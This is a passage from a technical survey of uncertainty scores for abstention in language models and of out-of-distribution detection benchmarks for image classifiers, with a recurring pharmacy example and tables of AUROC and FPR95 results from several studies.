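The number of samples matters more. If a model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all give that answer in 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰), and the estimated entropy will be zero even though the model sometimes answers differently. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) corrects for this by estimating the total probability of answers that have not yet appeared. In simulations with ten samples from 72 distributions, its estimator had consistently low error, especially when there were more possible answers than samples. The gain was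 less clear for detecting wrong language-model answers, where a variant of the estimator came third among the methods compared, with one other entropy-based score ahead of it.

Sampling ten answers also means generating about ten times as much text and then comparing the answers. The temperature has to suit the method too. Nguyen and colleagues found that their own sampling score did worse at temperatures as low as 0.5 or as high as 2.0.

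### The best score depends on the guarded model

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 scores on trivia questions, school mathematics and programming problems. The table gives the AUROC of five scores on TriviaQA, where each model answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Score | Access | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
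| Answer probability | Grey-box | 68% | 85% | 62% | 60% |
| P(True) | Grey-box | 65% | 86% | 52% | 49% |
| Stated confidence | Black-box | 58% | 73% | 60% | 52% |
| Agreement (Deg) | Black-box | 70% | 76% | 81% | 84% |
| Semantic entropy | Grey-box | 70% | 75% | 77% | 81% |

P(True) was the best of the five scores for Qwen3-4B but no better than guessing for Llama-3.2-3B. If a team switched from the first model to the second and kept P(True), its abstention wrapper would stop working. Recalibration wouldn't fix it, because a new threshold changes how many questions the system answers but not how the score ranks them. The team therefore has to compare scores again, as well as refit the threshold, each time it replaces the model. It can do both with the labelled answers it needs for recalibration, but it should choose the score on one part of them and set the threshold on another.

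Ou and colleagues rank Deg and a closely related method first when averaging over the Qwen and Llama models and all their measures. Both did much worse on DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model that the researchers used through an API. On TriviaQA, their AUROC was only 57%. This is likely because a stronger model gives the same answer to most trivia questions every time, whether or not it is right, so an agreement score can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Deg did better on mathematics, reaching 68%, while BSDetector, a black-box score that combines agreement with the model's assessment of its own answer, reached 81%.

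### Longer answers and written-out reasoning

Semantic entropy loses information as answers get longer. Nguyen and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini averaged 4.1 and 4.9 words per answer, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama-2-7B. Longer answers differ in more details, so fewer pairs imply each other and the number of clusters rises. When all ten answers are in separate clusters, discrete semantic entropy is always 2.30, so it can't distinguish ten near-identical summaries from ten unrelated ones.

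Their remedy is to drop the clusters and compare every answer with every other by word overlap, using a formula that gives the most weight to the closest matches. On the question sets, this raised the average AUROC from 79% to 83% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 80% to 84% for Phi-3-mini.

The difference was larger for one-sentence summaries. The researchers measured how much each score achieved of the possible gain from rejecting bad summaries, where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect rejection. When they judged summaries by a standard measure of similarity to a human-written one, discrete semantic entropy achieved 0.37 and the new method 0.64. None of these experiments tested answers of several sentences.

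Ou and colleagues found that most uncertainty scores improved when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 46% to 74%, and that of Deg from 46% to 88%. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, semantic entropy went from 53% to 50% and Deg from 55% to 60%, but both changes are within the margin of error for so few problems.

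Much of the practical gain in mathematics came from the model rather than the wrapper. Without reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B got almost every problem wrong, and its selective risk averaged about 98% over all answer rates. With reasoning, the average fell to 16% under semantic entropy and 9% under Deg. The AUROC figures without reasoning are imprecise because the model gave so few right answers.

### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

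Agreement and entropy scores measure whether a model is consistent, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it learned from its training data that the daily limit for ibuprofen is 2,400 mg, all ten sampled answers may give that figure. The entropy is then zero, as it would be for ten right answers. Taking a hundred samples wouldn't help, because the model would keep giving the same answer.

Such errors set a lower limit on selective risk. Suppose 600 of the pharmacy's 1,000 questions have zero entropy, and 72 of those answers are wrong. Even the strictest threshold accepts all 600, so the selective risk can't fall below 12%. The service could withhold some of these answers at random, but the rest would still be wrong 12% of the time.

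Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found this limit in practice in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical-exam questions. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a large group of questions had entropy near zero but included both right and wrong answers. For Ministral-8B on the biomedical questions, no entropy-based score could reduce the error rate to 15% unless nearly all answers were withheld. When the researchers used calibration data to set the threshold for a stricter target, the error rate on test data stayed well above that target.

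AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers. A score can rank most pairs correctly and still fail among the most confident answers. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 84% for Qwen3-4B, even though the answers with zero entropy were a mix of right and wrong. Phillips and colleagues therefore argue for also measuring the gap between the actual and target error rates at each threshold a service might use.

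Semantic entropy should work especially poorly on questions that invite a popular misconception. TruthfulQA consists of such questions, and *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 44% on it with Gemma-3-4B, slightly worse than guessing. On SciQ, a set of science questions, its AUROC was 75%.

### Adding a signal of correctness

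Phillips and colleagues add a second score that doesn't depend on scatter. They label a set of the model's answers as right or wrong, then train a simple classifier, called a correctness probe, to predict the label from the model's activations on the question. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC was higher than semantic entropy's for Qwen3-4B (89% vs. 84%), lower for Llama-3.2-3B (81% vs. 88%) and Ministral-8B (75% vs. 82%), and the same for Gemma-3-4B (75%).

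The two scores were only moderately correlated (0.34 to 0.54), so each can catch errors that the other misses. Among the Qwen questions with zero entropy, the probe often gave wrong answers a higher risk score. A small regression that combines the scores generally had lower selective risk and stayed closer to the target than entropy alone. For Ministral-8B on the biomedical questions, the combined score lowered the floor and followed strict targets more closely. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on the medical-exam questions, where adding the probe didn't reliably bring the error rate closer to its target. These were the hardest questions in the study, and Phillips and colleagues suggest that the probe is harder to calibrate when the model is right less often. They also trained the regression on the same data as the probe, which may make the combination look slightly better than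 it is.

Xu and colleagues use more of the model's internal state, on the premise that a model processes a question differently when it has learned the answer than when it is guessing. At each layer, they measure how much the blocks thought to store facts contribute to the internal representation, how far those blocks rotate it, and how closely it aligns with the directions typical of questions the model answers correctly. A trained classifier turns these measurements and the model's token probabilities into a confidence score.

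For Gemma-3-4B, this score had the highest AUROC on all six datasets. On TruthfulQA it reached 86%, compared with 70% for the next best score, P(True). On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it reached 72%, compared with 71% for plain token probability. The other scores were not trained on labelled answers, so some of the lead may come from the labels rather than from the geometry. Across the six datasets, the answers that the system chose to give were right 75% of the time on average, the best result in the comparison.

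Both remedies need white-box access, so a pharmacy that buys its model through an API can't use them. A team that replaces its model also has to label the new model's answers and retrain the probe or classifier. Xu and colleagues used 80% of their data to build the score before calibrating any threshold.

### Controlling the error among accepted answers

The conformal risk control in the previous section limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) controls selective risk instead, and works with any score, including black-box ones.

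Like learn-then-test, the method uses calibration data to compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers for each candidate threshold. It then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is below the target.

The choice of bound greatly affects how much data certification requires. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, can certify a 5% error rate with 95% confidence from 59 accepted answers with no errors. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but looser and requires 600. In the TriviaQA experiments with a 5% target, the Hoeffding version found no threshold in any of the 100 random splits of the data for six of the seven models.

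Dong and Shinnou used semantic entropy with ten samples per question. The table shows how much the system withheld on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, at a 10% target with the Clopper–Pearson bound. The third column gives the least possible abstention, calculated from the formula.

| Guarded model | Base error | Least possible abstention | Actual abstention |
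|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 27% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 12% | 23% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18% | 9% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 8% | 14% |

In this table, models with a lower base error needed less abstention, as the formula predicts, but the system always withheld well over the minimum share of answers. Some of the excess comes from the confidence bound, which kept the average error on test questions between 7% and 9% instead of 10%. The rest comes from the score's mistakes in ranking, which can matter more than the base error. For example, Qwen2.5-3B had a base error of 16% on TriviaQA, close to that of Qwen2.5-14B in the table, but the system withheld 48% of its answers.

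Qwen2.5-14B had a base error of 9% on TriviaQA, so the wrapper let nearly every answer through at a 10% error target. At a 5% target, the system withheld 38% of answers, although the minimum needed was 4%. A better model can therefore make a wrapper unnecessary at one target, while at a stricter one the wrapper still withholds far more answers than necessary.

The proof covers a list of thresholds fixed in advance and divides the permitted failure probability δ among them, but the experiments tested every observed score as a threshold at the full δ. Dong and Shinnou justify this by noting that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold. Error rates mostly stayed within the target, but they averaged 5.5% in the 14 CommonsenseQA splits where the method found a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5% target.

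The labels may also be lenient. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as correct if its similarity score with the reference answer was at least 0.6. By this standard, Vicuna-7B got only 17% of the questions wrong, compared with 41% on CommonsenseQA.

Xu and colleagues instead choose the answer rate first. The engineer decides, for example, that the pharmacist can handle 20% of questions, and the method sets the threshold at the matching conformal quantile of the uncertainty scores. With 99 calibration questions, the service is guaranteed to answer between 80% and 81% of new ones on average. Setting the threshold requires no labels, so after replacing the model, the chain could return the pharmacist's share to 20% by running typical questions through the new model and recomputing the threshold.

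A second formula, which does need labels, uses Bayes' rule to give a lower bound on how often the accepted answers are right. If a model is right on 70% of questions, and the service answers 60% of all questions and keeps 80% of the right answers, then 56 of every 60 accepted answers, or 93%, are right. The derivation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy, but this accuracy is only an estimate, so the bound is less certain than the guarantee on the answer rate.

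### Agents and long tasks

All these experiments treat abstention as a single decision about whether to give an answer, and withholding the answer changes nothing else. An agent that manages a pharmacy's stock, however, may cancel an order, find a new supplier and place a replacement order. If it becomes uncertain after the cancellation, stopping could be worse than continuing. Question-answering benchmarks contain no such cases, so they can't show when an agent should stop during a task or what it should undo.

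Small rates of error and interruption also build up over many steps. If 1% of accepted steps are wrong and the errors are independent, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong step. If the wrapper halts 5% of steps, only 36% of such tasks finish without interruption. Calibrating on complete runs, as Opoku and Banahene propose, avoids assuming independence, but someone has to judge whole runs instead of short answers.

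Agreement scores are also harder to apply. Sampling ten answers about ibuprofen changes nothing outside the model, but running a purchasing agent ten times would place ten orders unless the team built a simulation. Runs can also take different steps to the same good result, or agree because they share an early mistake. Phillips and colleagues say it is unclear whether the repeated confident errors or the probe's benefit carries over to long answers and multi-step reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues note that code and mathematical expressions would need a different measure of similarity.

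## Ten years of benchmarks on softmax-based out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input is one the model could answer at all, whereas an abstention score estimates whether the model's answer is right. Suppose the pharmacy chain adds a classifier that identifies pills from photographs, with the same 40 medicines as possible answers. If a customer photographs a dog's worming tablet, the classifier will name one of those 40 medicines because it has no other output. A detector should flag the photograph before the customer gets that answer.

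Researchers have studied out-of-distribution detection mostly with image classifiers. Many of their detectors use the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, or the layers just before it.

### Six scores and the access they need

In the table, zₖ is the logit for class k, T is a temperature, and f(x) is the list of activations in the network's last hidden layer for input x. For the Mahalanobis distance, μ_c is the average of those activations over the training examples of class c, and Σ is their covariance within classes.

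| Score | Formula | Access |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Largest value of exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | Grey-box (probabilities) |
| ODIN | Largest value of exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), after a small change to the input | White-box (gradients) |
| Maximum logit | Largest zₖ | Grey-box (logits) |
| Energy | −T ln Σₖ exp(zₖ/T) | Grey-box (logits) |
| Mahalanobis distance | Smallest value of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) over classes c | White-box (activations) |
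| Nearest neighbour | Distance from f(x), scaled to length 1, to its k-th nearest training example | White-box (activations) |

A high MSP, ODIN score or maximum logit marks an input as normal, while a high energy or distance marks it as unusual.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one photograph the logits (5, 1, 0). The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the MSP is 148.4/152.1, or 0.976. A second photograph gets (9, 5, 4). Each exponential is now about 55 times as large, so the MSP is again 0.976. With T = 1, the energies are −5.02 and −9.02, and the maximum logits are 5 and 9. By both measures, the second photograph is more normal. This helps if unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weak evidence for every class, because MSP depends only on how the evidence divides among the classes.

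Log-probabilities are the logits minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, so they are identical for the two photographs in the example. A customer whose API returns only log-probabilities can therefore compute MSP, but not the maximum logit or the energy.

A trained classifier may also give some classes higher raw logits than others regardless of the input, and this bias affects the energy. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) therefore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

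ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature, such as 1,000. It also uses gradients to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, then runs the network again. This shift tends to raise the probability more for normal images than for unusual ones. Computing the gradients requires white-box access, even though ODIN's output is a probability.

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which a class varies little. Suppose there are only two activations, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within a class. An input two units from the class average has a score of (2/2)² = 1 if the difference is in the first activation and (2/0.5)² = 16 if it is in the second.

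The nearest-neighbour score requires no assumption about the shape of each class, but it does require stored training activations. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1.2 million training images. At 1,000 activations per image, that is 1.2 billion numbers to recompute for every new network.

### From small classifiers to pretrained ones

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested maximum softmax probability (MSP) by mixing a classifier's normal test images with images from other datasets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, MSP separated the test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the AUROC was 91%. For a classifier of handwritten digits, MSP separated digits from printed letters with a lower AUROC of 85%.

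The digit classifier's top probability for random noise averaged 91%, yet the AUROC for separating noise from real digits was 90% because most real digits got an even higher probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence but useful for ranking inputs.

Later gains came largely from better networks. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reported that training a network on a large general dataset before its actual task improves OOD detection, even when accuracy barely changes. It also found that some existing techniques combine badly with pretraining. One method for coping with mislabelled training data lowered average error on CIFAR-100 from 55% to 53% for networks trained from scratch, but raised it from 39% to 43% for pretrained networks. This is a training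 method rather than a wrapper, but it shows that a helpful technique can become harmful when the underlying network improves.

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used a harder test, with normal images from CIFAR-100 and outliers from CIFAR-10. Researchers call this near-OOD detection because both sets contain similar animals and vehicles. In far-OOD detection, the outliers look quite different, such as images of house numbers. Fort and colleagues raised the best AUROC on the near-OOD test from about 85% to 96%. They also reached 96% when they informally tested themselves.

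The Vision Transformer (ViT) is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Fort and colleagues took a ViT that its developers had pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection with about 21,000 categories, and trained it further on CIFAR-100. For comparison, they did the same with two versions of Big Transfer (BiT), a network with an older convolutional design.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
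|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 87% | 81% | 82% |
| BiT, larger | 92% | 84% | 90% |
| ViT | 91% | 92% | 96% |
| ViT with convolutional first stage | 92% | 92% | 96% |

The jump from 85% to 96% came from changing both the network and the score. With the best network in the table, the plain MSP baseline reached 92%, and switching to the Mahalanobis distance added the other 4 points. The gain from switching scores also depended on the network. It was 6 points on the larger BiT but less than 1 on the smaller one.

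Accuracy doesn't explain the network's share of the gain. The larger BiT classified slightly more images correctly than the plain ViT, but its AUROC with MSP was 8 points lower. Pretraining mattered too. Fort and colleagues compared two ViTs with 89% accuracy, one pretrained on ImageNet-21k with its labels and one without them. With MSP, the AUROC was 89% for the ViT pretrained with labels and 81% for the other.

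### OpenOOD and repairs to the test data

Papers were hard to compare at this point because they used different datasets, and some tuned their detectors on the test images. OpenOOD is a benchmark that tests every detector on the same datasets with the same procedure. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K. No method was best on every dataset. MSP had an AUROC of 76% on near-OOD images and 85% on far-OOD images.

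The procedure sets aside separate outliers for tuning, from categories that don't appear in the test. Outliers used for training must also come from categories outside the test. The first version of OpenOOD let the categories overlap, which turned the task into ordinary classification because the detector already had labelled examples of the categories it was supposed to detect as unfamiliar.

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the outlier sets into near and far by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The gap between 76% and 85% therefore comes partly from this sorting, and doesn't show that detectors do worse as the subjects become more similar.

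Another test includes familiar objects in an unfamiliar form, such as a blurred dog, among the normal images. The classifier may still name the dog correctly, so the detector should accept it while rejecting objects from new categories. All the methods performed much worse on this test. In the pharmacy, a detector with this weakness would reject photographs of ibuprofen taken in poor light.

Several outlier sets included objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so benchmarks penalized detectors for correctly accepting them. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 11 popular sets, using EVA02-L, a strong recent classifier, and the best of 21 scores for each set. The average FPR95 was 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on samples that other researchers had cleaned by hand, so nearly half of the apparent failures came from errors in the test data. On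 one set of animal and plant species, FPR95 fell from 40% to 15%.

### CLIP and DINO backbones

Many teams now build classifiers on a backbone, a large pretrained network that turns an image into activations. OpenAI trained the CLIP backbones to match images with their captions. Meta trained DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images without labels. A team can freeze such a backbone and train only a final layer that assigns the classes.

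MSP fell behind the maximum logit on some of these backbones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on 14 networks with ImageNet-1K as the normal data. One of its outlier sets, ImageNet-OOD, consists of ImageNet-21k images from outside the 1,000 classes. On this set, MSP had an FPR95 of 77% with the older ResNet-50, slightly better than the maximum logit's 80%. With the largest DINOv2, MSP was worse, at 56% compared with the maximum logit's 45%. With a large CLIP backbone, the two scores tied at 69% on ImageNet-OOD, but the maximum logit was 10 points better on photographs of textures.

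Rozumnyi and colleagues tested more scores on a harder set of outliers from ImageNet itself. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any class. Two annotators examined each of these using a GPT-5.4 description, a reverse image search and comparisons with similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They found 655 images that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

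These images come from the same source as the normal ones, so a detector can't exploit differences in photographic style. They also misled the people who originally labelled ImageNet, so they are harder to detect than the outliers a typical service would receive.

The study tested 21 scores on eight classifiers. The table shows the FPR95 for six of the scores on five of the classifiers. Guessing would give 95%. Relative Mahalanobis++ is a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. It scales the activations to length 1 and subtracts the distance to the centre of all the training data, which reduces the influence of features that don't distinguish the classes.

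| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-L | DINOv2-g | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86% | 78% | 71% | 79% | 80% |
| Maximum logit | 87% | 74% | 68% | 72% | 72% |
| Energy | 89% | 75% | 67% | 71% | 71% |
| Nearest neighbour | 92% | 84% | 75% | 76% | 84% |
| Mahalanobis | 91% | 69% | 67% | 70% | 93% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80% | 71% | 65% | 70% | 64% |

The best detector, DINOv3 with relative Mahalanobis++, still accepted 64% of the outliers. With 655 images, the margin of error is up to 4 percentage points, so its lead over EVA02-L is weak evidence that it is better.

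The MSP row shows the effect of changing only the network. FPR95 is 15 points lower with EVA02-L than with ResNet-50, but only 6 points lower with DINOv3. Comparing MSP with relative Mahalanobis++ on the same network shows the effect of the score. Relative Mahalanobis++ lowers FPR95 by an average of 8 points across all eight classifiers, ranging from 2 to 16, with the largest reduction on DINOv3.

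Better networks helped far more on an easier set called NINCO, which other researchers had checked by hand for objects from ImageNet's classes. With the detection score that worked best for each network, FPR95 was 59% for ResNet-50 and 17% for EVA02-L.

Some scores got much worse on newer networks. The FPR95 of the plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 70% on DINOv2 to 93% on DINOv3, even though the classifier's accuracy rose from 89% to 90%. A new threshold wouldn't help, because FPR95 is already calculated with a separate threshold for each network. The nearest-neighbour score beat MSP on DINOv2 but lost to it on DINOv3. ASH, which removes most of the activations before computing a score, matched MSP on ResNet-50, but on five of the seven newer classifiers its FPR95 was between 94% and 96%, no better than guessing.

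Relative Mahalanobis++ held up best across the eight classifiers. Its FPR95 was always within 2.3 points of the best of the 21 scores, so a team that used it every time would have lost little compared with picking the best score for each classifier. But its developers published the scaling step only in 2025, and only the classifier built on DINOv3 uses a later backbone. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well the method will work on future backbones.

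### Naming the outliers in text

CLIP can classify images without any training on the classes. It turns the image and each class name into a list of numbers called an embedding, then picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's. A detector can apply MSP to these similarities after dividing them by a temperature, usually 0.01.

Suppose the picture of the Denison barb has a similarity of 0.28 with "electric ray", 0.27 with "goldfish", and much less with every other ImageNet class. The MSP is e²⁸/(e²⁸ + e²⁷), or 73%, so the detector may well accept the picture.

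A method called NegLabel adds names from outside the 1,000 classes and measures how much of the total similarity still belongs to ImageNet's own names:

score = Σ exp(sim/0.01) over ImageNet names ÷ Σ exp(sim/0.01) over all names

If the extra names include "Denison barb", with a similarity of 0.32, the score is (e²⁸ + e²⁷)/(e²⁸ + e²⁷ + e³²), or 2%, and the detector rejects the picture.

Fort and colleagues had tried a version of this idea in 2021. They gave CLIP the class names from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 94.8% without training on either. A small classifier on top of their ViT reached 98.7% with one labelled image per outlier class and 99.5% with ten.

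Both experiments assume that somebody knows what the outliers will be. Rozumnyi and colleagues dropped that assumption and tested eight CLIP-type models with extra names from two other sources. One was WordNet, a lexical database of English, from which NegLabel picks words unlike any class name. The other was GPT-5.4, which they asked for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class. The table shows the average FPR95 over the eight models, with iNaturalist plants as an example of outliers that differ clearly from ImageNet's classes.

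| Extra names | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP) | 80% | 61% | 42% |
| WordNet | 75% | 45% | 1% |
| Relatives from GPT-5.4 | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| Both lists | 59% | 41% | 5% |
| True names of the outliers | 14% | 5% | Not tested |

With the true names, FPR95 fell to 14% on the same images where the 21 scores had failed. The models therefore represent a Denison barb well enough to recognise it, and the difficulty is getting the right name on the list. The relatives from GPT-5.4 helped with the fish but hardly at all with the plants, for which the WordNet list was nearly perfect. Longer lists weren't always better, since FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k levelled off at 20 to 40 relatives per class and rose slightly when all the candidates from ten rounds of generation were used.

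Naming the outliers changes the task from noticing that something is unfamiliar to choosing from a longer list of known things. The pharmacy could add vitamins, sweets and common veterinary tablets to the list, and a CLIP-type model would probably catch many of them. A newly made street drug wouldn't be on the list, and it might look more like one of the medicines than like any of the added items.

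The list is plain text, so a team that changes models can keep it and only recompute the embeddings and the threshold. The GPT-5.4 list beat the WordNet list on Fi-ImageNet-1k with all eight models, and it worked better with newer ones. Its average FPR95 fell from 73% with the smallest CLIP model to 51% with SigLIP 2, a recent model of the same type. That 51% was about the best result of any practical method in the study, and better than the 64% from DINOv3's activations. Using the list also requires less access to the model than using activations, because embeddings are the ordinary output of such a model.

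### The case that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that the weak results come less from poor formulas than from the approach itself, because detecting outliers with a classifier trained only on normal classes is fundamentally flawed. MSP, energy and the maximum logit measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its classes to choose. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure whether the activations are far from those seen in training. Neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution.

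In the simplest example, a small network was trained to tell cars from trucks. When shown pictures of dogs, it called them trucks as confidently as it did real trucks. It had learned only the features that separate the two vehicles, and by those features the dogs resembled trucks. In another experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced activations for dogs that overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%.

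Detectors also mistake some in-distribution images for out-of-distribution ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and the classifier divides its probability among them. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Across the 14 networks and three outlier sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution inputs also accepted about two thirds of the outliers. The maximum logit, energy and entropy all averaged more than 60%. A text classifier did even worse, at 83% to 96%.

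Li and colleagues also estimated how well any distance score could do. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of both normal images and outliers, though a real detector wouldn't have the outliers to train on. On ImageNet-OOD, even this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC with the largest DINOv2 model. They call this shortfall irreducible, but it applies only to linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might do better.

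Ordinary detectors stayed well below that limit because they gave weight to irrelevant features. The Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average when the outliers were used to choose how many of the main directions in the activations to keep. But the best choice for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist, so an engineer can't tell which features to keep without knowing the outliers.

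Several proposed remedies have the same problem. An ensemble, for example, trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution. With enough normal data, the networks will agree on almost every input, including dogs that they all misclassify as trucks. Adding an "other" class helps only if its training examples resemble the real outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

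Modelling the normal data directly doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose normal inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and outliers come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives −2 and 2 the same density, so a detector that flags low-density inputs scores them equally, although 2 is far more likely to be an outlier. This detector has an AUROC of 86%, compared with 92% for one that flags high numbers, but choosing the better detector requires knowing where the outliers lie. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input x is an outlier depends on p(x | outlier)/p(x | normal), and normal data contain no information about the numerator.

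### How far the argument reaches

The mathematical argument correctly rules out a detector that works for every possible outlier, but the example of cars and trucks applies only to a network that has learned nothing else. A backbone pretrained on a wide range of images has features for dogs even if its final layer only distinguishes vehicles. This is probably why EVA02-L accepts only 17% of the outliers in NINCO, although its score still measures distance from the training data. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps, but they found that for difficult outliers, the number of useful features grows very slowly with scale.

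Some of the benefit may also come from having seen the outliers in pretraining. In a comparison of 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the collection from which the outliers come. The results of Rozumnyi and colleagues fit this explanation. ViT-B/16, which has 87 million parameters and was pretrained with ImageNet-21k's labels, had an FPR95 of 34% on ImageNet-OOD with its best score. DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion parameters and was pretrained without those labels, had 38%. A detector may therefore perform better on a public benchmark than on a product's own outliers, which are less likely to have been in the training data.

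The best reply to Li and colleagues is that users care whether an answer is wrong and may not care whether the input is out of distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting outliers as separate problems from the start, and used MSP for both.

Suppose the pharmacy's classifier receives 1,000 photographs. 900 show one of the 40 medicines, and the classifier misnames 90 of them. The other 100 show something else, so all 100 answers are wrong. A perfect outlier detector would stop those 100 errors and leave the other 90. A score that catches 70% of both kinds of error would stop 133 and leave 57, though it would also withhold some correct answers. If detectors are judged by how many errors they stop, MSP's low score for a photograph of two different pills is not a fault, since the classifier may well get that photograph wrong.

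The two sides agree that a classifier should still identify familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. If it recognises ibuprofen in poor light, the customer wants the answer. Li and colleagues say that many applications need models that cope with such changes rather than detectors that flag them. They found that training a network to be unsure about outliers, as outlier exposure does, reduced its accuracy on altered versions of its normal images by more than 10%.

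The reply is weaker for objects outside the 40 medicines. Every answer about them is an error, so a confident wrong name for a worming tablet counts against MSP however the team frames the problem. How much this matters depends on how common such photographs are and how harmful a wrong name would be. The team can find out by measuring selective risk on a realistic mixture of photographs, because AUROC for outliers or for errors would not show it.

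### What has lasted

MSP has lasted better as a baseline than as a detector. Gursoy and Mansard, who run their tests in the OpenOOD framework, describe it as still widely used. Several later scores now outperform it on DINO backbones, but most of them need logits or activations. MSP is the only one of the six scores available to a customer whose API returns only probabilities.

The evaluation method has also lasted. Researchers still mix a classifier's normal images with outliers from elsewhere and report AUROC and FPR95. But they have had to replace or clean many of the outlier sets, and results from before those fixes can be off by a factor of two.

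Most individual scores have changed rank from one network to the next. Gursoy and Mansard found the same instability with adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Several strong detectors performed close to chance on at least one of four networks, and the network varied by detector. Their own method combines a version of the energy score with two other signals. One estimates how small a change in the activations would alter the classifier's decision, and the other measures how much the probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. The method had the highest average AUROC on all four networks in a comparison with 15 other detectors. However, the attacks targeted only the classifier, and an attacker who also targeted the detector might do better.

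Out-of-distribution detection remains an open problem for outliers that closely resemble the normal classes. The pharmacy's pills are such outliers, because many tablets are small, round and white.

If the chain replaces the network behind its pill classifier, it can reset the detector's threshold with ordinary photographs and no new labels. It can refit a Mahalanobis score on the labelled photographs it already has. To check that the score still works, it also needs photographs of outliers, which it can reuse too. With 200 of these, the margin of error on FPR95 is up to 7 points, which is small enough to reveal a failure like that of the Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3 but too large to choose between two scores that differ by 2 or 3 points.

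## Benchmarks of anomaly detection on language-model inputs and outputs

The pharmacy's pill classifier knows 40 medicines, so a photograph of anything else is clearly outside its classes. The language model that answers customers' questions has no such list, and its developers trained it on much of the web. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) describes out-of-distribution inputs to a language model as those that differ significantly from the training data. Applying that definition requires knowing what the training data contain, but *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, notes that these data are often inaccessible or too large to explore. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) adds that free-form output makes the problem even harder to define. The web almost certainly includes advice on sedating horses, so a question about it may be familiar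 to the model even though the pharmacy shouldn't answer it.

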